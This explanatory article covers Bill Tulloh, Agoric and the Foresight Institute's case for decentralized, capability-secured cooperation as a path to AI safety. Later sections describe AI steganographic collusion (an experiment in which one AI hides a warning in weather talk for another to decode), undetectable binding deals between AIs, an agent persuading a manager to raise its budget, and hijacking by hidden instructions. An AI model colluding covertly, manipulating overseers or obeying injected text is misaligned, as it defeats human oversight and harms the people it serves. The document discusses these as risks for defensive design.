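# Bill Tulloh and the Foresight Institute on decentralized cooperation as a path to AI safety

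## Who Bill Tulloh is and what he has said at the Foresight Institute

Bill Tulloh is an economist and a co-founder of Agoric, a software company that builds tools for smart contracts. A smart contract is an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms, such as handing over goods once the buyer's payment arrives. Tulloh and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, Agoric's chief scientist, have written about how someone who gives a task to another person or to a piece of software can expect to get what they wanted, a problem that economists and programmers share.

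Miller and others have applied this thinking to the debate on artificial intelligence (AI). For safety, they would rather rely on many people, institutions and AI systems dealing with one another by consent, in markets and under contracts, than on one very powerful AI with the right goals. Software security would need to be strong enough that a bad actor among the participants could do only limited harm. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in San Francisco, has devoted a seminar series, a book and several workshops to this idea, mostly under the name Intelligent Cooperation.

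Tulloh's part in those discussions is hard to document because there is no known recording or summary of a Foresight talk by him. His views therefore have to come from papers he co-wrote, and the programme's case from colleagues who argued for it in public.

### From AMiX to Agoric

Agoric describes Tulloh as a former market manager at AMiX, the American Information Exchange. AMiX was an online market for information, and Agoric considers it the first smart-contracting system. Two of his later colleagues at Agoric also worked on it. Dean Tribble co-designed its negotiation process and its contract, and Chip Morningstar led the software development. A Foresight seminar with Morningstar in May 2021 also covered the sale of information. *Intelligent Cooperation* (King, 2021), the Institute's report on that year's seminars, says that contracts for such sales need a mix of automation and human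 judgement, because a program can check whether a delivery came on time but not whether it was any good.

According to Agoric, Tulloh also worked on two research projects at George Mason University in Virginia. He co-founded the Agorics Project, which studied the links between markets and computing, and helped lead the Virus Safe Computing research on software security, a recurring subject in his later papers. The word "agoric" comes from the agora, the Greek marketplace, and describes a software system in which programs trade services and resources through market mechanisms. For example, a program short of storage space would bid for it against other programs. Agorics was also the name of a company that Tribble founded and Microsoft later bought. The present company is Agoric, without the s. Tulloh has also worked in ordinary software businesses as a product manager and a director of business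 development.

Tulloh co-wrote all his relevant papers. *High-Tech Hayekians* (1990), with the economists Don Lavoie and Howard Baetjer, proposed research topics in the economics of computation. In *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* (2002), published in a volume of essays in Lavoie's honour, he and Miller compared social institutions with the boundaries that programmers draw between the parts of a program. Two later papers, both listed on Agoric's *Mark S. Miller* page, are about secure software. *The Structure of Authority* (2005), with Miller and Jonathan Shapiro, concerns least authority, the rule that a program or agent gets only the powers its task needs. *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (2013), with Miller and Tom Van Cutsem, concerns electronic rights, which are transferable claims, such as money or a share, that software represents and enforces.

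The short paper *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (Miller and Tulloh, 2016) bears most directly on AI. It borrowed the terms "principal" and "agent" from economics. A principal, typically an employer, asks for a task, and an agent, typically an employee, carries it out but may have other aims. Miller and Tulloh pointed out that the same relation holds when a person gives a command to a program, or when one part of a program calls on another, yet the literature on people and the literature on software barely overlap. Economists assume that human agents have their own interests and need persuading. Programmers, except in computer security, mostly assume that software isn't malicious and try to prevent accidental errors. User interface designers worry that a program will do what the user asked for rather than what the user wanted.

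Miller and Tulloh were already considering machine learning. They grouped systems that optimise an objective function with people who respond to prices, since both adjust their behaviour to a measure that somebody else can set. But the text is a five-page extended abstract for a programming conference, and it offers a way of classifying the problem without an experiment or a formal model.

Outsiders can't tell how much of any of these papers is Tulloh's. Miller and Tulloh's (2017) slides for a talk at the University of California, Irvine, also titled *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, label Miller "cs" and Tulloh "econ", which is about as close as the two come to describing a division of labour. Miller seems to have done the public speaking. Miller (2016) gave the hour-long invited talk on *The Elements of Decision Alignment* at the programming conference that July, and the programme lists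 him as the talk's only speaker.

### The Intelligent Cooperation programme

The Foresight Institute dates its work from 1986. It supports science and technology that it considers too early-stage, too interdisciplinary or too ambitious for established funders, according to *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* (Duettmann and King, 2022). Its fields include molecular machines, the biology of ageing, neurotechnology, space, and the computer science of secure cooperation between humans and AI. Christine Peterson co-founded the Institute, Allison Duettmann runs it, and Miller is a senior fellow.

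Blockchains, shared ledgers that work without a central record-keeper, were a late addition to this list. James Lewis, who wrote for the Institute's blog, recalled in Foresight Institute's *Blockchains, Cryptoeconomics, and Emerging Technology Risks* that the subject was new to him when it first appeared at the Institute's events, in a debate panel in November 2016, about a year before he wrote. More panels followed in 2017. Lewis connected the new interest to older ones in computer security and the risks of powerful technologies. He pointed to a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann on decentralized ways to reduce the dangers of cyberattack, nanotechnology and advanced AI.

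The Intelligent Cooperation group held its first recorded seminars in early 2021. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson gave the opening session. Foresight Institute lists it first in the series, before the talks of 8 February, but King's report dates it to 18 May, probably by mistake. The keynotes roughly followed the draft of a book. According to King, the group asked what is good about systems of voluntary cooperation, which technologies strengthen them, what threatens them, and how to extend them to other intelligences.

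In the opening session, the discussion of AI began with an observation about how engineers build it. In King's summary, society is acquiring many intelligent systems for particular tasks, and society and these systems are adapting to each other. As the systems grow more capable, they will, like people today, pursue goals in a world largely shaped by other agents with other goals. Much of the programme depends on this forecast about the form AI will take.

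Cooperation is voluntary, in the sense used here, when each party is free to refuse. In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) connects this with the economic term "Pareto-preferred", which describes a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, by each party's own standards. Duettmann offers a rule of thumb that a world of voluntary dealings should, on the whole, move in Pareto-preferred directions, because people tend to consent only to what they expect to benefit them. In his talk of 8 February 2021, Miller called this tendency "paretotropism", after the way plants grow towards light.

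King's report has 31 entries for the year, and only three of their titles mention AI. Economists and builders of cryptocurrency systems far outnumber AI researchers. The speakers included the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith on how markets discover prices, Tyler Cowen on economic growth, and Gernot Heiser on an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security. Peter Norvig, then at Google, and Gillian Hadfield spoke about AI. Hadfield compared AI alignment with contracts whose drafters cannot foresee every case.

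Alex Tabarrok's session in May covered a fairly typical mechanism, the assurance contract. Many projects would benefit everyone, but nobody wants to pay for them alone. Under an assurance contract, each person promises money on condition that enough others do the same. In Tabarrok's "dominant" version, the organiser pays a prize to those who pledged if the total falls short, so they gain from either the project or the prize. King reports an experiment in which such refund bonuses raised the success rate by 20 to 50 per cent, enough to cover their cost.

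The series also included a proposal that is hard to reconcile with voluntary cooperation as Duettmann defines it. In April 2021, Glen Weyl presented a scheme in which owners set a price on their own property and must sell to any buyer who meets it, which takes away their freedom to refuse.

The draft became *Gaming the Future* (copyright 2022), by Duettmann, Peterson and Miller. Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* page lists it as 182 pages long and published by the Institute. The three also published it online as a "living book" and met readers on Sundays in May and June to go through it chapter by chapter. In their *Gaming the Future Book Club* invitation, they offered bounties to readers whose ideas improved the text. Duettmann published a simplified version in October 2024.

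Two terms from the book's chapter on AI recur throughout the dispute. A singleton is a single AI or organisation powerful enough to dominate the world. A multipolar world is one in which many AIs, people and institutions hold power and none dominates. The book argues for keeping the world multipolar and bringing AI systems into it as new participants.

In October 2022 the programme moved from talks to projects. Miller chaired a two-day workshop in San Francisco on cryptography, security and AI, with more than sixty participants. Most came from cryptocurrency firms and universities, but some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. According to Duettmann and King's summary, Miller's talk mainly warned that the software people use to cooperate is very insecure, and that AI is removing the limits of human effort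 that have so far held back those who would exploit it.

Jonathan Passerat-Palmbach of Imperial College raised a difficulty for the decentralized approach the workshop favored. Large models such as GPT-3, then the leading example, were highly centralized for reasons of logistics and security, which he thought wasteful and unfair. A decentralized alternative would need suitable governance, privacy and incentives, and someone would have to finance it as a public good. Tabarrok had addressed that financing problem the year before, on a much smaller scale. The working groups' proposals included a prize for usable security and a scheme to share extraordinary profits from AI.

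Another workshop followed in 2023. That year's Vision Weekend in France, one of the Foresight Institute's regular gatherings, also had an Intelligent Cooperation panel. The panellists debated whether powerful AI should be open or closed, according to the Institute's *Vision Weekend France* recording. By March 2026, the website menu above the Institute's *Debates about the future* (2016) recording listed "Secure AI" as a focus area, but not Intelligent Cooperation.

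### Where Tulloh's name appears and where it does not

Tulloh's colleagues appear at nearly every stage of this history, including two panels in 2017 that he was not on. According to Steve Omohundro's *Building Better Futures on Blockchains* (2018), Miller joined Omohundro, Christopher Allen, Brian Behlendorf and Simone Syed on a Foresight panel in May. A second panel, on 3 July, discussed blockchains and object capabilities. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a software object and gives the right to use it. The concept is central to the security papers Tulloh co-wrote. Foresight co-organised the July event and shared the notice, which lists Miller, Zooko Wilcox, Brian Warner, Jorge Lopez and Arthur Breitman as panellists and Michael Casey as moderator.

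Tulloh is also not among the keynote speakers in King's report for 2021, though at least four people from Agoric's team are: Miller, Morningstar, Kate Sills and Chris Hibbert. Miller, Tribble and Sills attended the 2022 workshop, but Tulloh is not on its agenda or participant list. He is not on the 2023 participant list either.

The podcasts follow the same pattern. Miller and Tribble discussed their company's methods in the Foresight Institute's *The Agoric Approach to Computing*, Sills spoke about property rights, and Miller returned alone to discuss misconceptions about AI risks in the institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids*. The book club's guests included David Friedman for the chapter on voluntary cooperation, Trent McConaghy and Omohundro for the AI chapter, and Stuart Armstrong and Robin Hanson for the last chapter. The acknowledgements in Duettmann's 2024 version list about three dozen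 seminar speakers and readers of the draft, but not Tulloh.

These lists cover speakers, registered participants and people who sent comments. They would not include someone who only sat in on a members' seminar or discussed the ideas with Miller at the office. They also begin in 2016, when Foresight had already been holding gatherings for about thirty years, and Tulloh may have spoken at an earlier one.

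Tulloh's published work connects most closely to the Foresight programme through a list he and Miller made in 2016 of six ways to keep an agent to its task: explain the request, limit the agent's rights, set its incentives, inspect how it works inside, monitor what it does, and rely on reputation. *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, gives nearly the same list in plainer words, with "selecting an agent" in place of reputation, and proposes extending it to more advanced AI. Miller contributed to both texts, so we can't tell from the overlap which ideas were Tulloh's.

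## The case for markets and voluntary contracts over a single controlling AI

The case begins with an argument the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) made against central planning. Nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people. A farmer knows which field floods, a shopkeeper knows which customers pay late, and much of this changes before anyone could report it to a planning office.

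Hayek thought that prices solve this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price goes up, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know what happened at the mines. People act on local knowledge and a few prices, and together they produce an order that nobody planned. According to VoxEU, Hayek saw the market as an information-processing system. He also opposed wage floors, collective bargaining and much public spending, but the argument about AI relies only on his point about knowledge.

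### Markets inside computers

Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thought that programmers had run into the planner's problem too. They wrote in *Markets and Computation* (1988) that early programs were small enough for one mind to manage. As programs grew, one part would change data that another part relied on, and the whole program would fail. Programmers responded with encapsulation, which packages data with the code that may use it as an "object". Other objects can send it requests but can't tamper with it. Miller and Drexler thought programmers had reinvented property rights, since a protected space lets a programmer plan without tracking what everyone else is doing.

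Memory and processor time still lacked owners. A common kind of scheduler gives every running process an equal turn, so a process that splits itself into ten gets ten turns and leaves the others a smaller share of the time. In the agoric system that Miller and Drexler proposed, the machine's owner charges objects for both resources. Objects bid for processor time in an auction and pay rent for memory, then pass these costs on to whoever they serve, perhaps with a royalty added. The system evicts an object that nobody will pay to keep.

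Prices then settle questions that a central rule would settle badly. Suppose an object has worked out a result that others keep asking for. It should keep the result in memory if

s < r × c

where s is the cost of storing the result for an hour, r is the number of requests per hour, and c is the cost of working it out again. When memory becomes dearer, s rises, and objects throw out their less useful results first.

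Agoric lists two companion papers from the same year, one of which gives algorithms for the auctions and negotiations. Miller and Drexler considered the approach workable, but they admitted that no programming language for open networks yet supported trade in basic computing resources. They also didn't want a market for everything, and expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Negotiation and accounting have costs, which is why firms exist, and for small transactions those costs outweigh the benefit.

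In *High-Tech Hayekians* (1990), Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh approached the subject from economics, aiming to apply economic principles to computing and computing techniques to economics. Tulloh and Miller later identified the knowledge problem as the theme that connects all of Lavoie's work, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

### How strangers rely on each other

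Prices show what is scarce, but they don't account for how people can depend on strangers whose plans they don't know. In *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* (2006, though their 2016 paper dates the chapter to 2002), Tulloh and Miller thought Hayek's followers had neglected this. Those economists had written much more about prices and general rules than about the shop fronts, standard contracts and particular markets that people use every day to work out what others will do. The economist Ludwig Lachmann called these "secondary" institutions, as distinct from the "fundamental" institutions of property and contract.

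Tulloh and Miller compared secondary institutions to the interfaces between software objects. An interface specifies which requests an object accepts and what it will do in response. Similarly, two parties need to agree only on what will be done, even though one knows why it is wanted and the other knows how to do it.

*Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions* (Liberty Matters, 2018), by one of the chapter's two authors, gives the example of Claire, who wants to send her mother a birthday card, and Paul, who specialises in delivering birthday cards from Claire to her mother. Their plans fit perfectly until Claire wants to write to her sister, which Paul's service doesn't cover. A post office takes any letter from anyone to any address. It can serve plans that nobody had thought of when it opened, and it can change how it moves the mail without upsetting its customers. Property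 and contract underlie institutions like the post office, much as a programming language underlies the objects written in it. They give everyone the same rules about who controls what.

Tulloh and Miller explain in *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order* that property stops other people from interfering with the things a plan needs, while the interface keeps the plan from depending on details of how others do their work. An institution can also add services without making existing customers adjust, provided it keeps its old promises. People can know too much about each other's plans as well as too little. According to Liberty Matters' *Some Final Thoughts on Secondary Institutions* (2018), detailed knowledge makes coordination easier in the situation people expect and harder in any other.

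Tulloh and Miller observe that economists usually treat hidden information as a danger, while programmers hide it on purpose. Both attitudes make sense for AI. People will use an AI system because it knows things they don't, and for the same reason they will struggle to check its work. Tulloh and Miller were writing here about human institutions, but Miller, with Peterson and Duettmann, turned the analysis into an argument about advanced AI.

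### From markets to AI safety

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper for a March 2017 colloquium on catastrophic risk, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann claim that civilization is already a superintelligence, one that combines people, institutions and machines to solve problems that no individual could. It has no utility function, meaning no single score to maximise, but it tends to grow in certain directions. To the extent that voluntary dealings drive this growth, human wishes already shape it. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann would rather strengthen this tendency than design a replacement, because they doubt that any designed goal would clearly serve people better or that the world would agree to adopt one.

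The Foresight Institute's book, *Gaming the Future*, argues that whoever builds a singleton has to decide what it should want, and philosophers have never settled what is good even for humans. A means can also become a goal in itself. Parental care evolved only as a means to reproduction, yet parents love their children for their own sake. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller suspect that something similar could happen in machines, in ways a designer couldn't predict.

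Duettmann, Peterson and Miller take James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, as their model for doing without such predictions. Madison assumed that officials would have aims of their own. The Constitution therefore gave each office limited powers and set institutions against one another, even though this made government slower. The framers cared most about avoiding tyranny and less about achieving a perfect government. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller want a similar arrangement for AI, in which many systems with different goals hold each other in check. Miller also contrasted Madison's approach with a takeover by one AI in Foresight Institute's *Fireside Chat on Computational Market Places @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*.

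A second argument is that trying to build a singleton could provoke a war. If one of the countries with nuclear weapons comes to believe that a rival will soon control an AI able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack while it still can. The Foresight Institute's book calls this first-strike instability. The belief alone creates the danger, even if such an AI is impossible to build. The rival's good intentions don't help much, because the other country has no reason to trust them.

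This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, since it needs no assumption about what AI systems will want. It is less clear that the argument favours markets, because a company that seemed about to win an economic race outright could cause the same panic. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller reply that competition over intelligence is dangerous only when the winner can use force, and they would protect the world with secure computers and an "active shield" of systems that monitor one another. Peterson and colleagues say that such a shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force". The proposal therefore still relies on a rather central power, although many parties would design the shield in the open and deploy it together.

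The Foresight Institute's book claims that, in a voluntary world with many powers, "we need not worry about [future intelligences'] goal structure". Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to survive and acquire resources. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller answer that these drives do no harm if the AI can satisfy them only by offering others something they accept, such as payment for more computing power.

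This argument depends mostly on two conditions. The AI must be unable to steal or coerce, and it must remain small compared with everyone else put together. The book concedes that once a single entity is nearly as large as the rest of the world, the general expectation that dealings will be voluntary can collapse. So the approach replaces the hard problem of giving an AI the right goals with the hard problem of making sure that consent can't be bypassed. The second problem may be easier, but the argument doesn't establish that it is.

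### Six ways to keep an agent to its task

In such a world, people would still have to get particular AI systems to do particular jobs. Miller and Tulloh used the example of sending a parcel. The sender picks a reputable courier, hands over only the parcel, gives the address, pays, and tracks the delivery. Suppose a firm uses all six methods on an AI purchasing agent hired to buy 100 printer cartridges on a budget of $5,000.

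| Method | What the firm does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Picks an agent that other buyers rate highly | The ratings come from smaller orders |
| Inspect | Reviews how the agent works inside | Reviewers miss a well-hidden trick |
| Allow | Caps spending at $5,000 and approves a list of sellers | The agent can still make mistakes within the limits |
| Explain | States the model, the quantity and the date | The firm leaves out something it took for granted |
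| Reward | Pays the agent a tenth of what it saves | Bad goods may be the cheapest |
| Monitor | Tests the cartridges and rates the agent | The money may already be gone |

The reward alone works badly. Good cartridges at $45 each cost $4,500 in total, which saves $500 and earns the agent $50. A dishonest seller's $20 refills ruin the printers, but they cost $2,000 in total and earn the agent $300. The firm could write a cleverer reward, but it would have to foresee every trick. Limiting the agent to approved sellers is simpler and removes the most tempting bad deal.

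Miller and Tulloh drew this situation as overlapping regions. One contains actions that harm the principal, another contains actions that benefit the agent, and the worst danger is where the two overlap. They accepted that nobody can limit an agent to exactly the powers it needs. A practical limit can allow some harmful actions if it blocks those that would benefit the agent. The purchasing agent might still send the cartridges to the wrong office, but it gains nothing by doing so, and the firm will notice.

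Inspection and monitoring can also support each other, which Miller and Tulloh call "cross bracing", because each can catch faults the other misses. In one of their examples, a loop that runs once too often looks fine to a reviewer but fails a simple test. In another, code that misbehaves only when a variable equals 72374928 passes every test, but a reader would wonder why the number is there. A purchasing agent secretly built to favour one seller on certain orders would be similar to the second example, in that inspection could reveal what testing missed.

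Their slides also warn that inspecting code can miss malicious bugs. For a 2007 dissertation on voting machines, Ka-Ping Yee had experts search about 400 lines of deliberately simple code for such bugs, and no expert found all three. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from billions of learned numbers, which are far harder to read than 400 lines of code. The firm would therefore have to rely less on inspection and more on limits and monitoring for an AI purchasing agent than Miller and Tulloh's examples suggest.

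### Would these institutions hold among more capable agents?

In the Foresight Institute's book, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller write that people have struggled with the alignment problem for thousands of years, and that the U.S. Constitution kept most of its structure through an industrial revolution. They also count large organisations among the superintelligences that people have learned to live with.

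The record supports Madison's design principle that a system shouldn't depend on the goodwill of its members, but it contains much less evidence about members far more capable than people. A state or a corporation can outthink an individual, but it consists of humans, who work at human speed and can leak information, quit or refuse an order. An AI organisation might have no humans in it.

The experimental evidence comes from weaker participants. Miller and Drexler described laboratory markets in which people could only make and accept bids for meaningless tokens, and prices still moved quickly to the level that economic theory considers best. Spencer Star got comparable efficiency from simple trading programs. These results suggest that a market can work without clever traders, but they don't show whether it would survive traders clever enough to get around its rules. Miller and Drexler also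 warned that the case for agoric systems "cannot rest on analogy alone".

In the Foresight Institute's book, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller blame human cruelty to animals on the lack of voluntary arrangements between species. This example counts against the case for voluntary contracts, because humans are the more capable side and have mostly not set up such arrangements. They answer that people, unlike animals, can put the boundaries in place before the stronger party arrives.

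Some institutions should carry over to AI better than others. Law can only punish a violation afterwards, as Miller and Drexler noted, whereas software can make it impossible. If the purchasing agent's spending cap has no flaw, the agent can't exceed it, however intelligent it is. The effect of shame and fear of a bad reputation depends much more on what the agent is like. This is why Peterson and colleagues treat trustworthy computer security as a precondition for everything else. They expected knowledge of how to build AGI (AI that surpasses people at all intellectual tasks) to spread quickly, even if the first one stayed locked up. Most of the necessary security techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s, but using them would mean rebuilding software worth trillions of dollars. Peterson and colleagues thought a major attack would more likely drive people back to familiar methods that don't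 work than prompt them to rebuild.

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller also have doubts about cooperation itself. People are bad at hiding their motives, and the Foresight Institute's book attributes much of civilization's stability to this weakness. AI systems may not share it. In an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it wasn't supposed to disclose, but it could talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers couldn't make sense of the answer, but a second AI recovered the hidden warning and adjusted its recommendation.

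AI systems might also make promises that people can't match. Two programs that can read each other's source code could prove in advance how each will behave, and research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that such programs might cooperate where one would normally expect betrayal. People could use such programs to work together without having to trust each other. Alice and Bob, for example, could each publish an agent that hands over their half of a project once the other half arrives. But checks and balances work only while the parties remain rivals. If AI systems can strike binding deals with one another that people can neither join nor detect, many separate AIs could act as one. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller have no design that rules this out, and they suggest that society may have to develop one gradually.

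In 2017, Peterson and colleagues raised another problem, one that even perfect consent would not solve. If AGI makes human skills nearly worthless, people could be free to refuse every offer and still have little to sell. Since the returns to capital would be enormous in such an economy, Peterson and colleagues suggested giving people capital through a gradual, one-time distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space.

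## How object capabilities and smart contracts let agents deal without trust

Voluntary dealing protects people only if nobody can take what others refuse to sell. Among programs, this depends on what each program can do, and on most computers a program can do nearly everything its user can. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, use the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its own window, respond to the player and write the score to a file. Ordinary operating systems also let it delete any of the user's files, search the user's email and send spam. Solitaire probably doesn't do these things, but an attacker who found the right bug in it could.

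### From file names to object capabilities

Two Unix commands for copying a file show where a program's excess power comes from. If a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program cp receives only the files' names and has to open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. If the user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files and passes the program cat a direct connection to each. Cat then needs only the right to read one file and write to the other, although Unix still runs both programs with all of the user's powers.

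An object capability is an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use the object it refers to. Handing the cat command an open file lets it read that file, and object capabilities control access to every object in a program the same way. A program without a reference to the payroll file can't read it, so the system doesn't need a separate list of who may read what.

A program can hold a reference only if it had the reference from the start, created the object the reference points to, got the reference from whoever created the program, or received it in a message from another program that already holds it. Sending a reference in a message is called delegation. Two groups of objects with no references between them can never connect. If a single object links them, whatever passes between them depends on that object.

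A holder can also pass on a weaker capability. The slides for *Writing Asynchronous Cross-Chain Smart Contracts* give the example of an object that stores text. Its creator keeps a version that can read and change the text, while everyone else gets a version that can only read it. Agoric calls such a restricted version a "facet". Owners can also put a small program called a caretaker between the recipient and the object so that they can revoke access later. The caretaker forwards requests until the owner switches it off.

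### Why security has to follow the design

Miller and colleagues argue that the common practice of giving a program a fixed list of permissions when it starts can't achieve least authority, because what a program needs changes as it runs. A spreadsheet program needs whichever file its user opens, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be. A generous list leaves the program dangerous, and a strict one leads to constant requests for permission. They would rather let the user's choice also grant the permission, so that double-clicking a file both selects it and gives the program the right to edit it.

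This applies Hayek's argument about planners to permissions. A central administrator would have to understand the duties of every part of every program to give each part only the permissions it needs. Whoever makes a request already has that knowledge. Miller and colleagues therefore think security can't be added afterwards, any more than a programmer can make a system modular "by adding a modularity module".

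They apply the same reasoning at four scales: the people in an organisation, the programs a person runs, the modules in a program, and the objects in a module. Organisations have long limited what each employee can access. In one example, Barb has access to her own work and shares some of it with Alan. But when she opens a spreadsheet called killer.xls, Excel can do anything she can, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it could delete her files and email the spreadsheet to her friends. Her colleague Doug uses two experimental tools, CapDesk and Polaris, to give Excel access to only the file he opens. Even then, any routine inside Excel, including the one that calculates square roots, could overwrite his spreadsheet, and limiting that routine would mean rewriting Excel.

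Miller and colleagues claim that the gains at different scales multiply. They picture a grid with a row for each program and a column for each asset. The height of a row stands for the chance p that an attacker corrupts the program, and the width of a column stands for the damage d to the asset. The total exposure is the area of the cells where a program has power over an asset:

exposure = the sum of p × d over those cells

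Suppose Barb has four programs, each with a 1 per cent chance of corruption, and four assets worth $1,000 each. If every program can reach every asset, her exposure is 16 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $160. If each program can reach only one asset, her exposure is $40. If the modules inside each program were restricted just as well, it would fall to about $10.

These figures are only an illustration, and Miller and colleagues admit they don't yet know how to quantify the effect. They also acknowledge that the limits depend on the software that enforces them, so an attacker who takes over the operating system gets past all four levels at once.

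### Money and an exchange through escrow

When Alice sends Bob a capability, she keeps her own copy, and both of them can use the object it refers to. This is a problem for money, because Alice hasn't paid Bob until she can no longer spend the money herself.

In *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh show how to build money that only one party can hold at a time out of references that can be copied. An issuer, such as a bank, runs "purses", objects that each hold a balance. To pay Bob $10, Alice creates an empty purse, moves $10 into it and sends him a reference to it. Bob can't tell whether the purse is genuine, or whether Alice will empty it before he gets to it, so he tries to deposit $10 from it into his own purse. The issuer's code looks up Alice's purse in its own table, checks the balance, and only then changes both balances. Once the deposit succeeds,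 the money is in a purse that Alice can't reach.

Bob now has his money, but Alice has only his word that he will deliver. If the goods are electronic rights too, an escrow program can remove this risk. Suppose Alice wants to trade $10 for seven of Bob's shares, and a share issuer runs purses for shares in the same way:

1. Alice puts $10 in a fresh purse, and Bob puts seven shares in another. They give the escrow program references to these purses, and to empty ones for the proceeds.
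2. The program checks that both sides mean the same money from the same issuer, and likewise for the shares.
3. It moves the $10 and the seven shares into new purses of its own.
4. If both deposits succeed, it pays the money to Bob and the shares to Alice. If either fails, or someone cancels in time, it refunds whatever it holds.

The check on issuers prevents fraud. If the program used Alice's purse to create the escrow purse, she could supply a fake that confirmed deposits without moving any money, and get the shares for free. If it used Bob's purse, Bob could steal the money. Genuine purses of the same currency share one purse-making function, so the program compares Alice's and Bob's functions and goes ahead only if they match.

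The code for cancelling needs similar care. Otherwise, Alice could send a cancellation that the program would treat as confirmation that both deposits had succeeded. Miller and colleagues wrote their contract so that a cancellation can never trigger the swap. By their count it has 42 lines of code, and a mistake in one of them could have given away Bob's shares.

What Alice and Bob can lose depends on who cheats:

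| Who cheats | What Alice can lose | What Bob can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The other party | Time | Time |
| The escrow program | The $10 | The seven shares |
| The money issuer | All the money she keeps there | The seven shares, if his $10 is worthless, and any money he keeps there |
| The share issuer | The $10, if her new shares are worthless, and any shares she keeps there | All the shares he keeps there |

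Miller and colleagues analyse only cheating by Alice or Bob and assume that the issuers and the escrow program are honest. The other rows follow from what each participant can access. A dishonest escrow program can't take Alice's savings, because she gave it a purse with only $10 in it. An issuer isn't limited in this way, since the money or shares exist only in its records. Alice and Bob can therefore deal without trusting each other, but both have to trust the issuers and whoever runs the escrow program.

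Alice and Bob might not find anyone who specialises in running an unusual contract. Miller and colleagues propose a general "contract host" that runs any code the parties agree on. Bob sends the host the code and gives Alice a single-use token. Alice sends the host the token and her own copy of the code, and the host lets her take part only if the copies match. She then knows which contract she has joined, but she still has to understand what it does.

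### Offer safety

An honest host can still run a faulty contract. Sills (2019), in *Offer Safety*, cites an analysis of nearly a million Ethereum contracts, quite a few of which could lock up assets forever, send them to strangers or delete themselves. Agoric's framework, Zoe, therefore separates holding assets from deciding who gets them. According to Agoric's *Zoe Overview*, Zoe holds the assets and the contract receives only information about them.

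Each party submits an offer to Zoe that states what it will give and what it wants. Suppose Alice offers $10 for seven shares. According to Agoric's *Offer Safety* documentation, Zoe guarantees that she will get at least seven shares or a full refund. If a malicious contract tries to give Bob both the money and the shares, Zoe blocks the transfer, because Alice would have neither. It would also block a trade that gave her only six shares for her $10.

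Alice also needs a way to get her refund. Agoric's *How Zoe ensures you won't leave empty handed* describes three kinds of offer: one she can withdraw at any time, one that ends at a deadline, and one she can't withdraw. Once an offer ends, the contract can't block the payout. But if Alice gives up the right to withdraw, a contract that never resolves her offer could hold her money indefinitely. When Agoric wrote this, it had designed protection against contract crashes but hadn't yet added it to its test network.

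With Zoe, a cheating contract can waste Alice's time or make her miss a good deal, but it can't take her $10 and give her nothing. She still has to trust the issuers as much as before, and she now has to trust Zoe instead of the contract. Trusting Zoe is easier to justify because many contracts share it, so experts can concentrate on checking one piece of code.

Sills also warns that a contract can produce a wrong result without breaking the guarantee, for example by choosing the wrong winner in an auction. Zoe allows this because the rightful winner gets a refund. The guarantee also doesn't ensure a fair price. If Alice offers $10 for shares she could have bought for $6, the contract can take the full $10.

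### An AI agent with a budget

The same tools could limit the AI purchasing agent that has to buy 100 printer cartridges for at most $5,000. The firm puts $5,000 in a new purse and gives the agent references to the purse and to one supplier's ordering service. Both references go through caretakers, so the firm can revoke them. The agent can't spend more than $5,000, buy from anyone else or read the staff's email. These limits hold even if an attacker hijacks the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions in a product description, because the attacker gains only the powers the agent had.

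The agent can still waste the $5,000 by ordering the wrong cartridges, or by handing the supplier the whole purse and getting nothing back. Zoe could prevent the second mistake if cartridges were electronic rights, but they are physical objects. At most, Zoe could hold a voucher for them, and someone would still have to open the boxes to check what was in them. If the agent writes an offer for the wrong cartridges, Zoe will enforce that offer as written.

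An agent may also get around its limits through people. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller and colleagues say a program's authority includes both what it can do directly and what it can bring about through others. The software keeps the agent within its budget cap but lets the finance manager raise the cap, so an agent that can write to the manager may be able to talk them into a bigger budget.

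Agents can also combine their powers. Suppose one agent can read a firm's payroll but can't contact outsiders, while another can email outsiders but can't read the payroll. Each seems safe alone, but if they can exchange messages, they can leak the payroll together. The firm would therefore have to consider what every group of connected agents could do jointly. Hidden messages, like the remark about clouds in de Witt and colleagues' experiment, would make such cooperation hard to notice.

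A general assistant is harder to limit than a purchasing agent. Miller and colleagues considered email programs the worst case among everyday software, because an email program needs both the address book and network access. They proposed dividing the program into modules so that, for instance, the encryption module never gets the address book. A developer can't easily divide a single AI model this way, since anything the model reads may influence anything it does. The firm could split the work among several AI agents with different capabilities, but then it would have to worry about collusion again.

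### Capabilities for AI agents in 2026

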